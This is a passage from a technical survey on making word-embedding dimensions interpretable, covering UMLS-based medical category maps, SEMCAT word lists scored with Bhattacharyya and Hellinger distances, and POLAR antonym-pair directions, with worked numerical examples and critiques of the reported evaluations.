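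The last row of the table shows that the outcome need not be that bad in principle, because even then the category term still determines which matrix is best among those with orthonormal columns (at right angles and of length 1). But the best one is hard to find. According to *Infeasible Deterministic, Stochastic, and Variance-Reduction Algorithms for Optimization under Orthogonality Constraints* (2023), a small weight leaves the columns far from orthogonal, while a large one makes the problem ill-conditioned. The penalty becomes so steep that only tiny steps are safe, and these make little progress on anything else.

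Erogullari and colleagues got nearly perpendicular directions within 300 rounds of training, and the directions still separated images with a concept from images without it almost as well as before. This is encouraging, but their check depends only on how the images rank, so a direction can change somewhat before the result gets worse. They also offer a separate weight for chosen pairs, which would suit medical categories. One could relax the penalty for a structural and a functional type that share most of their members, and keep it strict for "Hormone" and "Fungus".

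### What a score means

Suppose that the category term is exactly zero and that a word's vector is a mixture of category vectors, a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ and so on. Its score on dimension i is then aᵢ, the amount of category i in the mixture. This is not the same as its similarity to category i. Let "Pharmacologic Substance" be (1, 0) and "Hormone" (0.6, 0.8), which again have a cosine of 0.6, and take two invented word vectors, (0.8, 0.6) for insulin and (0.8, −0.6) for aspirin:

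| Word | Cosine with "Pharmacologic Substance" | Cosine with "Hormone" | Score on "Pharmacologic Substance" | Score on "Hormone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| aspirin | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

Both words are equally close to "Pharmacologic Substance", yet aspirin scores more than three times as high on it. The "Pharmacologic Substance" vector points partly towards "Hormone". Aspirin's vector doesn't, so its mixture needs a large amount of "Pharmacologic Substance" and a negative amount of "Hormone" to cancel the hormone component. If "Hormone" were not on the list, both words would score 0.8. Adding a category can therefore change the scores on all the others. The orthogonality penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

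Medically, insulin is fully both a drug and a hormone. Its higher score on "Pharmacologic Substance" than on "Hormone" in the medical experiment is therefore no evidence that it is more of a drug. The gap is a property of the vectors and could have several causes. MEDLINE articles may discuss insulin more often as a treatment than as something the pancreas secretes. The definition of "Hormone" may have produced a poor category vector. Or one of the many other chemical types may account for part of what would otherwise count as "Hormone". The first cause would fit the reading that Jha and colleagues suggest, but the experiment does not rule out the other two.

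The category term pushes each category vector towards a score of 1 on its own dimension. A category vector of length 0.5 needs a column at least 2 long to reach that score, while one of length 1 needs a column at least 1 long. Categories with varied members tend to have shorter vectors and therefore longer columns, which exaggerate differences between words. The penalty pulls all columns back towards the same length, but this lowers the scores for categories with short vectors.

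### Predicting semantic types

Jha and colleagues tested their map against the semantic types that UMLS assigns to each concept, which they had not used to build the map. They ranked the dimensions by score for every concept in the vocabulary and checked whether the top 5, 10 or 15 matched the concept's true types. For comparison, they trained a linear model directly on the type assignments, with the same embeddings as input, and built a version of their map without neighbours from the knowledge graph. The last row below is the chance that randomly picked dimensions give a hit for a concept with one type.

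| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model trained on the types | 0.732 | 0.857 | 0.925 |
| Map with graph neighbours | 0.522 | 0.683 | 0.762 |
| Map without graph neighbours | 0.423 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| Random choice among 133 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.113 |

For the top five dimensions, the map is about 14 times as accurate as random choice, so the definitions and the graph clearly carry usable information about the categories. But the five highest dimensions of a medical term contain a match only about half the time, and for nearly a quarter of the terms even the top fifteen contain no match. There is no figure for the single highest dimension, which most readers would look at first.

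Random choice is also a weak baseline. If a concept has two types and matching one is enough, the chance of a hit rises to 0.07 for five dimensions and 0.21 for fifteen. The paper does not explain how it counts such cases. The sizes of the types matter even more, because a program that always names the most common types can do well without using any information about the word.

Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, give an idea of how uneven the types are. They sorted nearly half of a 20,000-word medical vocabulary into 127 UMLS categories, then discarded those with fewer than 5 or more than 250 words. The remaining 93 categories had 62 words on average, or fewer than 6,000 in all, so thousands of words must have belonged only to discarded categories, nearly all of them to the large ones. If MeSH terms are similarly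 uneven, always guessing the fifteen largest types would easily beat 0.113, but without the counts for each type we can't tell how close it would come to 0.762.

The exact number of types hardly affects the comparison, since with 127 types the chance level for the top five is 0.039 instead of 0.038. But the type assignments can differ between UMLS releases, and Jha and colleagues do not say which one they used. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) surveyed publications that add UMLS knowledge to language models and found widespread gaps in how they report the release and the filtering of the data.

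Adding neighbours from the knowledge graph raised accuracy by 0.099, 0.126 and 0.110. This closed between 32% and 42% of the gap to the trained model, which is a lot for one extra sum with a weight of 0.1. The trained model is also linear and starts from the same vectors, so its remaining lead suggests that the embedding contains better directions for the semantic types, which averaging the concepts in a definition misses. The size of that lead is uncertain because Jha and colleagues write that the model used all the labels and mention no concepts held back for testing. If they tested it on the concepts it had learned from, its score of 0.925 is too high.

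Jha and colleagues don't compare their method with the simplest way to score a word, which is to take its cosine with each category vector and skip W. Idahl and colleagues did roughly this when they scored Wikipedia pages by their distance from a concept centre. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 0.522 comes from the category vectors and how much from the matrix. Jha and colleagues also don't report results for other values of β, so the effect of the orthogonality penalty on this test is unknown. Some of the errors may arise because the test compares scores across dimensions, and a dimension with a long column can enter the top five for too many words. Dividing each column of scores by its standard deviation would correct for this without changing any direction.

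### Is the method unsupervised?

Jha and colleagues describe their method as "unsupervised in nature" because they train on no semantic labels. This is correct in the narrow sense that the program never gets an example of a concept together with its type. But experts chose the 133 categories, wrote their definitions and arranged the concepts in a hierarchy, and the method depends on all three. Samadi and colleagues call it supervised. "Weakly supervised" is probably the best description, because people supply the knowledge but not as labelled examples. Labels could also have indirectly influenced the result through the weights 0.1 and 0.2, which came from experiments. If the experimenters picked the values with the best accuracy on semantic types, the test was not entirely independent.

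Definitions and labelled examples require different work. Adding a category to the medical map takes a paragraph of text. *Supervised Understanding of Word Embeddings* (Yerebakan, Bhatia and Shinagawa, 2020), from Siemens, uses labelled examples instead. A person names a few words on a topic, and the program adds random words as counterexamples and trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier whose output is a probability. It then ranks the whole vocabulary, the person marks the highest-ranked words as right or wrong, and the cycle repeats. The final weights are a direction in the embedding space, like a column of W.

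Yerebakan and colleagues collected 32,686 positive and 15,774 negative examples for 30 such classifiers, more than 1,600 per dimension, and held back 10% of the labelled words for testing. The average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of members found and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88. This score can't be compared with the medical accuracies, because each classifier only has to separate one topic from its counterexamples, while the medical test has 133 categories competing for a few places. Still, it suggests that a single direction can represent a topic well, given enough labelled words.

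These classifiers are independent, and no term in the training keeps their directions apart. Adding a topic therefore leaves all existing scores unchanged, but two similar topics may end up with almost the same direction. This independence makes the scores easier to explain than those of the medical map, because a "hormone" score would mean closeness to known hormones, whatever other topics are on the list.

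### Later work

The medical map has had little visible influence on later work. Samadi and colleagues cite it but did not include it in their experiments, which compare two ways of making medical embeddings sparse. For each dimension, they took the words with the most extreme values and calculated what percentage of each UMLS category's words were among them. The highest percentage was the dimension's score. For GloVe vectors, the average score rose from 8.6 to 18.1 with SPINE, a neural network, and to 9.9 with the sparse coding of Faruqui and colleagues. The sparse dimensions have no names until someone compares them with UMLS, whereas the medical map's dimensions are named in advance. Both approaches use UMLS categories, so testing them side by side would have been fairly simple.

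Garcia-Olano, Onoe and colleagues (2021), in *Biomedical Interpretable Entity Representations*, describe their work as the first to link interpretable embeddings to a system of biomedical types, and do not cite the 2018 paper. Their model has a similar last step, which multiplies a vector by a matrix with one direction per category and then converts each score into a probability. The vector comes from a BERT model that reads the term in its sentence. They used 68,304 Wikipedia categories instead of the semantic types because Wikipedia offered many more types for each term.

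With so many categories, neither the category term nor the orthogonality penalty could come near zero, and Garcia-Olano and colleagues use neither. They train a separate yes-or-no decision for each category on 37 million examples. A program assembled these examples by linking terms in PubMed abstracts to UMLS concepts, and those concepts to Wikipedia pages. Four experts rated the accuracy of 500 examples at 4.13 out of 5 on average. If a program can produce millions of acceptable labels, there is much less reason to infer a category from a one-paragraph definition.

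*QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar recent work. It also builds medical dimensions from UMLS, but does not cite the earlier map. Each of its 8,855 dimensions is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it describes adverse drug reactions. A language model wrote the questions from groups of similar articles and the UMLS concepts that occur in them. Tang and colleagues tested one version with a trained classifier for every question and another without training, which compared the text's vector with each question's vector by cosine similarity and kept the 256 best matches. The 2018 experiment did not include this comparison between trained and untrained versions. The untrained version had an average score of 38.0 out of 100 for finding relevant documents, against 32.2 with the classifiers.

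Overlapping dimensions are a problem for this method too, since several of the 256 questions may be nearly identical. Tang and colleagues leave the question vectors unchanged and deal with the overlap during selection. Their program picks questions one at a time, favouring those that match the text but differ from the ones already picked. The retrieval score rose to 41.1, but the score for clustering, which groups articles by topic, hardly changed. When they withheld the UMLS concepts from the language model that wrote the questions, the retrieval score fell to 37.7. This loss is proportionally much smaller than the one Jha and colleagues saw without graph neighbours, plausibly because a language model's training already covers a good deal of medicine, whereas a program that averages vectors has only the information in the definitions and the graph.

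## Maps computed from lists of category words

Şenel and colleagues build their map from a list of example words for each category, without definitions or a knowledge graph. For each of the 300 dimensions of a GloVe embedding, they measure how much the values of a category's words differ from those of all other words. These measurements form the category's column in the transformation matrix. A formula gives every entry directly, without gradient descent.

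### The SEMCAT word lists

The lists form a data set called SEMCAT, with 110 categories and 6,559 different words. The average category has 91 words. That makes about 10,000 entries, so a word belongs to about one and a half categories on average.

Şenel and colleagues started from 168 word lists on an educational website. They dropped lists whose words share only a grammatical property, such as being verbs or compound words, and lists they thought too specific, such as good luck symbols. They also removed every word outside the 50,000 most frequent in English Wikipedia. The existing data set HyperLex has 1,399 categories but only about two words in each, which is too few to estimate how the values of a category's words are spread along a dimension.

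HyperLex also contains only "is a" relations, while SEMCAT groups words much more loosely. Its "Science" list includes "atom", "microscope" and "scientist", and its "Cooking" list includes "bake", "dough" and "grill". A high score on "Cooking" therefore means a word is related to cooking, whereas a UMLS semantic type identifies what kind of thing a concept is.

Mixing verbs and nouns in one list may make the resulting direction less accurate. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) compressed static embeddings by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. Analyzing verbs, nouns and other word classes separately preserved the similarities between verbs and between adjectives better than analyzing all words together. If word classes vary along partly different directions, a single direction for "bake" and "dough"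 would represent both less well than separate directions.

The lists also differ greatly in length, with a standard deviation of 56 words. When *Optimal synthesis embeddings* (2024) reused SEMCAT for a classification experiment that needed at least 100 words per category, only 30 of the 110 categories had that many.

### Why a plain average misleads

The obvious way to see whether a dimension represents a category is to average the category's values on it. Şenel and colleagues give three cases from their own embedding where this goes wrong:

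| Category | Dimension | Average of the category's words | Average of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| jobs | 221 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| jobs | 57 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| car | 133 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

The "jobs" words have similar averages on dimensions 221 and 57, but only dimension 57 distinguishes them from other words. Almost any set of words would average about 0.37 on dimension 221, so we can't learn anything about jobs from their average of 0.38 there.

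On dimension 133, the average for words in the "car" category is close to the average for the whole vocabulary, but their values vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.15 compared with 0.35. Şenel and colleagues take the smaller spread as a possible sign that the dimension encodes the category.

They therefore use the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap and takes both the average and the spread into account. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), it is

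B = ¼ ln[ ¼ (σₚ²/σ_q² + σ_q²/σₚ² + 2) ] + ¼ (μₚ − μ_q)² / (σₚ² + σ_q²)

where μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of the category's words on one dimension, and μ_q and σ_q those of all other words. B is 0 when both means and both spreads are equal, and it has no upper limit.

For "car" on dimension 133, the variances are 0.15² = 0.0225 and 0.35² = 0.1225. Their ratios are 0.18 and 5.44, so the first term is ¼ ln[¼ (0.18 + 5.44 + 2)] = ¼ ln 1.91 = 0.161. The means differ by 0.04, so the second term is ¼ × 0.0016 / 0.145 = 0.003. The distance is 0.164, and 98% of it comes from the difference in spread.

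Şenel and colleagues do not report the two standard deviations for "jobs". If both were 0.35, the distance would be 0.245 on dimension 57 and 0.0001 on dimension 221, a contrast that is not visible in the plain averages. The largest distance for any category and dimension in their embedding was 0.63.

Adding up the distances over all 300 dimensions shows how strongly the embedding represents a category. "Metals" had the highest total and "pirate" the lowest. Şenel and colleagues attribute the high total for "metals" to its few, tightly clustered words. Part of that total may be due to chance, because the distances can't be negative, so random differences always increase the sum. For n words drawn at random from a normal distribution, the expected distance is about 1/(4n) per dimension. Over 300 dimensions, that adds up to about 0.8 for a random list of 91 words and almost 4 for a random list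 of 20. Şenel and colleagues compare all categories with a random list of 91 words, which is too low a baseline for categories with fewer words.

### From distances to scores

Multiplying the embedding by these distances would not yet give sensible scores, and Şenel and colleagues make three corrections first:

1. They standardise the embedding, so that every dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
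2. They divide each category's 300 distances by their sum. Without this step, "metals" would have far larger weights than "pirate".
3. They restore the sign. A distance is positive whether the category's words lie above or below the others, so the weight becomes negative where the category's mean is the lower one.

Multiplying the standardised embedding by these weights gives the scores.

The third step causes a problem for dimensions like 133. The car words average slightly less than the rest, so the weight is negative, −0.164 before the division. A typical car word lies 0.11 standard deviations below the general mean and gains 0.02 from this dimension. A word two standard deviations below the mean gains 0.33, although it is far from the car words. The car words are distinctive here because they cluster near the middle, and this clustering increases the distance. But a linear score can only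 rise or fall along a dimension, so multiplying by the weight gives the highest scores to words outside the cluster. Şenel and colleagues do not report how much of the total weight comes from differences in spread, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The second step equalises the sums of the weights but not the lengths of the columns. A column with equal weights on 3 dimensions has a length of 0.58, while one with equal weights on all 300 has a length of 0.058. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, scores in the first category vary ten times as much. In the data, a few dimensions dominate "math", while "animal" and "tools" are spread over many. Categories concentrated on a few dimensions may therefore appear too often among a word's highest scores, like the long columns in the medical map.

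### Finding words left out of the lists

Words that helped to determine the weights would score well, so Şenel and colleagues test the map on other words. In this category retrieval test, they compute the weights from a random 60% of each category's words and check whether the remaining 40% rank near the top of the category's dimension. If a category has n held-out words, they remove the words used to compute the weights from the ranking and count how many held-out words are among the top n, 3n and 5n. They average the results over ten random splits, and categories with more held-out words count for more.

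For comparison, they also project the embedding using category averages, where each weight is the category's mean on that dimension. To see how many dimensions matter, they repeat the test keeping only the k largest weights per category and setting the rest to zero. The 25 largest Bhattacharyya weights did better than any number of category-average weights, including all 300.

This comparison favours the Bhattacharyya map, because Şenel and colleagues standardise the embedding for it but not for the averages. On dimension 221, the general mean of 0.37 contributes to the average for "jobs" and, in much the same way, to the averages for most other categories, so a word with a high value there scores higher in nearly all of them. This fits their observation that projection onto averages gave each word much more uniform scores across categories. Subtracting the general mean first would remove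 the shared part, but they did not test this. Their result shows that the whole procedure beats uncorrected averages, but not how much of the lead is due to the Bhattacharyya distance.

*Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* (2026), which studies a constructed language with a very small vocabulary, still uses averages, taken over the vectors of 108 words in 27 categories. It corrects for uniformly high scores differently, by counting a word as close to a category only if their similarity exceeds the word's mean similarity across all categories by at least one standard deviation.

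Some apparent errors come from gaps in the lists. "Soldier" scored high on "jobs", "people", "pirate" and "weapons", although SEMCAT lists it in none of these categories. Being a soldier is a job, so the high score on "jobs" is right. Retrieval figures therefore underestimate how many of the top words fit the category.

### Hellinger distance and density estimates

Ficsor and Berend (2020), in *Interpreting word embeddings using a distribution agnostic approach employing Hellinger distance*, kept this procedure and changed the way it compares distributions. They replaced the Bhattacharyya distance B with the Hellinger distance,

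H = √(1 − e⁻ᴮ)

which always lies between 0 and 1. The bound matters most for sparse embeddings, where a category's values may hardly overlap with the rest and B can grow towards infinity. According to *Word Emdeddings through Hellinger PCA* (2013), which used it to build word vectors from co-occurrence counts, the Hellinger distance is also a true distance in the mathematical sense. This has no bearing on the map, which only ever compares a category with the remaining words.

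H rises whenever B rises, so with the same estimates of the distributions both distances rank the dimensions for a category in the same order, but in different proportions. Suppose the spreads are equal and a category's words lie 0.9 standard deviations above the others on one dimension and 0.3 on another. B is then 0.101 and 0.011, a ratio of 9 to 1, because it grows with the square of the difference. H is 0.31 and 0.11, a ratio of about 3 to 1, which matches the ratio of the differences. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, 3 to 1 is also the best ratio for separating the two groups. Bhattacharyya weighting therefore overemphasizes the strongest dimensions, and Hellinger weighting largely corrects this. But it also enlarges the weights that arise by chance. For a random list of 91 words, B is about 0.003 per dimension and H is about 0.05.

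The other change concerns the assumption of normality. In the embedding that Şenel and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, 255 of the 300 dimensions passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and a normal one. On the other 45, the gap averaged only 0.016. Ficsor and Berend used ready-made GloVe vectors from a corpus of 6 billion words, and only 183 dimensions passed. Both tests used a dimension's values for the whole vocabulary. The formula for B also assumes that the values for the few dozen words in each category are normally distributed, and neither study reports testing this.

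To avoid the assumption, Ficsor and Berend used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves into one smooth distribution that can take any shape. The overlap of two such distributions p and q is ∫√(p(x)q(x)) dx. B is minus the logarithm of the overlap, and H is the square root of (1 minus the overlap).

They set the width of the bell curves to 0.2 throughout, which may be too wide for compact categories. If the values are on the same scale as in the "car" example, the smoothing raises the standard deviation of the car words from 0.15 to 0.25, but that of the vocabulary only from 0.35 to 0.40. The distance between the two distributions then drops from 0.16 to about 0.06.

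The retrieval test again used 60% of each category's words to compute the weights. With all 300 weights, these percentages of the held-out words were near the top:

| Distance | Distribution | Top n | Top 3n | Top 5n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya | normal | 15.6 | 33.2 | 44.3 |
| Hellinger | normal | 16.1 | 34.7 | 44.9 |
| Bhattacharyya | density estimate | 16.1 | 33.6 | 45.3 |
| Hellinger | density estimate | 16.2 | 34.4 | 45.1 |

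Random choice would put about 0.1% of the held-out words in the top n and 0.5% in the top 5n, so all four versions capture real structure. They are much less useful for compiling word lists, because a person would have to discard most of the candidates, even allowing for good words missing from SEMCAT. An average category has 36 held-out words, of which about 6 would be among the top 36 candidates and 16 among the top 182.

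The differences between the versions are too small to show which is best. The held-out entries total about 4,000, so half a percentage point is about 20 words. Ficsor and Berend don't report repeated splits or a margin of error. The order also depends on the number of weights. Under the normal assumption, Hellinger leads by 0.5 points in the top n with all 300 weights, but Bhattacharyya leads by 0.7 points with the 75 largest. Hellinger did slightly better on the paper's measure of interpretability. The best argument for density estimates is that they extend the method to embeddings whose values are far from normal, such as sparse ones, but the experiments cover only dense GloVe vectors.

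Performance fell only slightly when each category kept only its 62 largest weights, a fifth of the total. All versions then found between 15.2% and 15.6% of the category words in the top n. The categories are thus spread over dozens of dimensions, but not evenly over all of them.

### Word lists that grow with expert labelling

SEMCAT's lists are fixed, and the weights depend on whatever the website's editors happened to include. Yerebakan and colleagues instead let the lists grow, with a person correcting the program's suggestions after each round. Their vectors come from fastText, a relative of word2vec, and they scale the 250,000 most frequent words to length 1. For a word vector u, their logistic regression gives the probability

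p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·u + b))

where w holds one weight per dimension and b shifts the threshold. Since all vectors have length 1, every word above a given probability lies within a fixed angle of w.

The negative examples are especially useful. In an illustration with diseases, "cancer", "pneumonia" and "effusion" are positive examples, and "lung", "liver" and "diagnosis" are negative ones. A direction averaged from a medical definition can confuse organs with diseases, but here a person explicitly labels "lung" as not a disease. SEMCAT has no such labels, because it treats all words outside a category the same, whether they are closely related to it or completely unrelated.

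The classifiers' F1 score of 0.88 can't be compared with the 16% retrieval rate either, because a held-out SEMCAT word has to rank above nearly all of a 50,000-word vocabulary to be retrieved. An average SEMCAT category also has only about 55 training words, a small fraction of the number each classifier had.

A few words can be enough to train a rough classifier for a category. Yerebakan and colleagues trained one on "smoking", "smoker" and "tobacco" and applied it to German and Dutch vectors already aligned with the English ones. The eight highest-ranked words in each language all related to smoking. The researchers also show that one static vector can score high on two topics. "Playing" ranked near the top for both a classifier built on "play", "bat" and "run" and one built on "play", "script" and "art".

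They then used the classifiers' weights as the starting values of a layer in a neural network that determines patients' smoking status from 3,846 sentences in medical reports. This network had a higher F1 score than one with random starting values in that layer. However, the first network combined the classifiers with a randomly initialised layer, and they do not report whether the two networks were the same size, so some of the gain could come from extra capacity. The dimensions remained readable after training. The top words for "family" still included "mother", "father" and "grandmother", while those for a dimension with random starting values included "whiner", "meanie" and "youngling".

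### Treating dimensions one at a time

The Bhattacharyya and Hellinger maps weight each dimension separately, whereas logistic regression fits all the weights together. This matters when dimensions are correlated. For example, two standardised dimensions might have a correlation of 0.8, both among a category's words and among all others. The category's words average 1 higher on the first dimension and the same as the others on the second. Both distances give the second dimension a weight of 0, which leaves the two groups one standard deviation apart. Subtracting 0.8 times the second value from the first keeps the difference of 1 but reduces the standard deviation to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the groups are 1.67 standard deviations apart. The second dimension contains no information about the category on its own, but subtracting it removes variation in the first that is unrelated to the category.

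*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) deals with this problem when it looks for the dimensions that encode grammatical properties. It fits a normal distribution to several dimensions jointly, including their covariances, so it can judge a dimension by what it adds to the ones already selected. However, *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found that with this approach, adding a dimension sometimes lowered the estimated amount of information, although the true amount cannot decrease. It concluded that the normal distribution describes some dimensions poorly.

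Working dimension by dimension also makes the map depend on the embedding's axes, which training sets more or less arbitrarily. In the example with differences of 0.9 and 0.3, the Bhattacharyya weights point about 6 degrees away from the first axis, while the true difference between the groups points 18 degrees away. Rotating the space so that the difference lies along one axis removes the error. The same words can therefore get different scores even when the similarities between them are unchanged. Şenel and colleagues trained a second embedding from other starting values and found similar totals per category and similar numbers of prominent dimensions, but they did not compare the words' scores. Rotating one embedding at random and repeating the retrieval test would have been a more direct check.

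There is little reason to expect categories to line up with single coordinates. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) analysed word2vec vectors for groups of related nouns. One principal component separated plants from animals, and two others separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Each principal component generally combines many coordinates. In their theory, splits at the same level of the hierarchy are equally strong, so even a single component can mix two splits.

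The effect on accuracy is harder to estimate, because neither study of SEMCAT compares its map with one fitted to all dimensions together. Related work suggests a modest but variable gain. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) revises a measure of embedding quality that matched single dimensions with linguistic properties. The new version uses all dimensions at once, and its score does not change when the space is rotated. Across 21 embedding models, the measure's correlation with performance rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for sentiment analysis and from 0.39 to 0.50 for parsing, but fell from 0.75 to 0.73 for metaphor detection.

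Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, compute directions from labelled words without favouring any axis. Their method, DensRay, looks for the unit vector q that maximises

α Σ (q · d)² − α′ Σ (q · d′)²

where d runs over the differences between words with different labels, d′ over the differences between words with the same label, and α and α′ are fixed weights. The solution is an eigenvector of a single matrix, so it needs no gradient descent either, and it turns with the space when the space rotates. In eight tests on sentiment and concreteness, DensRay's rankings of unseen words had an average rank correlation of 0.581 with human ratings. A linear support vector machine reached 0.618. Both use all the dimensions jointly, so the choice of method still matters once the correlations are taken care of.

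Treating the dimensions separately has one practical advantage with short lists. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation per dimension, which 55 words can provide. A full covariance matrix for 300 dimensions has 45,150 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from one category. The covariance of the whole 50,000-word vocabulary is easy to compute, however, and combining it with the category's mean would account for the correlations without requiring longer lists. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, use covariances between dimensions to estimate category vectors in large language models from word lists.

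## Maps built from pairs of opposites

A dimension made from a UMLS type or a SEMCAT list has a name for only one end. A high score on "Hormone" means the word is related to hormones, but a low score shows only that it isn't. A dimension defined by a pair of opposites has a name for each end, and the score shows which one the word is closer to. Psychologists built rating scales on this principle long before word embeddings existed.

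### The semantic differential

*The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1967; first published in 1957) describes a method called the semantic differential. A participant rates a word, such as "love", on a series of scales, each with seven spaces between two opposites, such as "rivalry" and "friendship". A mark near one end means a strong association with that opposite, and a mark in the middle means no clear relation to either. The method has no fixed list of scales, so researchers choose the ones that suit their subject.

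Ratings on different scales tend to be correlated. When people rate something as soft, for example, they also tend to rate it as kind. Three underlying dimensions account for much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) relates them to valence, dominance and arousal, the terms used in emotion research.

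### POLAR

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, apply the semantic differential to a trained embedding, with word vectors in place of human ratings. They took antonym pairs from two existing data sets, which left 1,468 after they removed duplicates. For each pair, they subtract one word's vector from the other's to get a direction. The directions become the rows of a table D, with N rows for N pairs. A word with the vector w then gets the scores s for which

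Dᵀs = w

In other words, the scores are the amounts of each direction that add up to the word's vector. D is usually not square and has no ordinary inverse, so Mathew and colleagues use the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written with a plus sign:

s = (Dᵀ)⁺w

If no combination of directions equals w exactly, the pseudo-inverse gives the closest one. If several combinations equal w, it gives the one whose scores have the smallest sum of squares. In the notation S = EW, the transformation matrix W is D⁺. Computing it for all 1,468 pairs takes less than five seconds.

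Mathew and colleagues illustrate the method with "Alaska" and the pairs "cold–hot" and "soft–hard". With invented vectors of length 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| cold | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| hot | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| soft | (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) |
| hard | (−0.36, −0.48, 0.8) |
| Alaska | (0.64, −0.48, 0.6) |

"Cold" minus "hot" is (1.2, 0, 0), and "soft" minus "hard" is (0.72, 0.96, 0). The third coordinate cancels out because all four words share it. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) gives this cancellation as the main reason for subtracting, since a large common component dominates the individual vectors in many embeddings. The combination of the two directions closest to "Alaska" is 0.83 times the first minus 0.5 times the second, or (0.64, −0.48, 0). Alaska therefore scores 0.83 towards "cold" and 0.5 towards "hard".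 Its third coordinate, 0.6, is lost because both directions are zero in that coordinate.

Alaska gets a "hard" score for the same reason that aspirin gets a negative "Hormone" score in the medical example. Alaska's vector is at right angles to the "soft–hard" direction, but that direction has a cosine of 0.6 with "cold–hot". Scoring Alaska as "cold" therefore also adds some "soft", which the "hard" score cancels.

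Adding a near-synonym to the list can change which dimension is strongest. Suppose "icy–boiling" has exactly the same direction as "cold–hot". The smallest scores that still give the same combination are then 0.42 for each pair. "Soft–hard" stays at 0.5 and becomes Alaska's strongest dimension, although Alaska's vector has not changed. Mathew and colleagues describe a word by the five dimensions with the largest absolute scores, so an antonym list with many temperature pairs could hide a word's link to temperature.

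### When the number of pairs approaches the number of dimensions

With 1,468 pairs and 300 original dimensions, the directions can normally reproduce every word vector exactly, so the map loses no information. With 200 pairs, the map finds the closest approximation to each vector. Near 300 pairs, the scores become unreliable, and Mathew and colleagues left this region out of their plots. They explain that D becomes ill-conditioned, so a small change in a word vector can cause a large change in its scores.

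A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which are nearly parallel, and a word is at (0.5, 0.1). The only combination that gives the word's position is −9.5 times the first direction plus 10 times the second. If the word moves to (0.5, 0.11), the scores change to −10.5 and 11. Adding a third direction, (0, 1), makes many solutions possible, and the smallest scores for the original word are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10. Having fewer pairs than dimensions makes the directions less likely to be nearly redundant, while having many more lets the program avoid extreme scores. When the numbers are equal, there is normally exactly one solution, so the program has to use it even if the scores are extreme.

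The condition number limits how much relative errors can grow. For random directions in 300 dimensions, it is about 10 with 200 directions, typically around a thousand with 300, about 6 with 600 and less than 3 with 1,468. Antonym directions overlap more than random ones, so their condition numbers are probably higher. Mathew and colleagues call the problem a "minor inconvenience", since users can choose fewer or more pairs. They also mention regularization but did not try it. A small penalty on the size of the scores would rule out solutions like −9.5 and 10.

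### Choosing the pairs

Mathew and colleagues compare three ways of selecting a smaller set of pairs:

- Random selection draws pairs by chance. They repeat it and average the results.
- Variance maximization projects the whole vocabulary onto each direction and keeps the pairs on which words differ most.
- Orthogonality maximization starts with the highest-variance pair, then repeatedly adds the pair with the lowest average inner product with those already chosen.

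Choosing by variance doesn't prevent near-duplicates, because two pairs with almost the same direction also have almost the same variance. The orthogonality rule should avoid them, but the published formula uses signed inner products. If "cold–hot" is already in the set, "boiling–icy" has a strongly negative inner product with it and so scores better than a pair at right angles. Taking absolute values would fix this. Both methods beat random selection on tasks only when the set was small.

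The quality of the original list matters too. For "apple", the strongest dimension was "apple–orange", followed by "touch–vision". Apples and oranges are not opposites, and a high score for "apple" on a scale with "apple" at one end is hardly informative. For "star", the top five included the overlapping pairs "sky–water" and "sea–sky". In a human judgement study, people mostly agreed with POLAR's top one or two dimensions, but much less with the rest.

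Mathew and colleagues don't scale the directions to equal length, which may make doubtful pairs more prominent. True antonyms occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are often close together, a problem that *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) tries to reduce. Subtracting one antonym's vector from the other's leaves a short direction, while unrelated words such as "company" and "loneliness", another of the top pairs for "apple", probably leave a longer one. When there are far more pairs than dimensions, short directions get lower scores. For an average pair among 1,468, halving the length of its direction reduces its scores to about 59% of their original size.

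Short difference vectors are also more sensitive to noise. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 differ by a vector of length 0.63. If each has a random error of length 0.3, the error in the difference is about 0.42, two thirds of the difference's length. Averaging the differences from ten such pairs for the same property reduces the error to about 0.13. POLAR uses one pair per dimension, which makes the dimensions easy to name but does not average out the error.

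### Densifier and DensRay

When there are lists of words for both ends of a scale, a program can rotate the embedding until one axis separates them. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, introduced this approach as Densifier. For a single axis with the unit vector q, it maximizes

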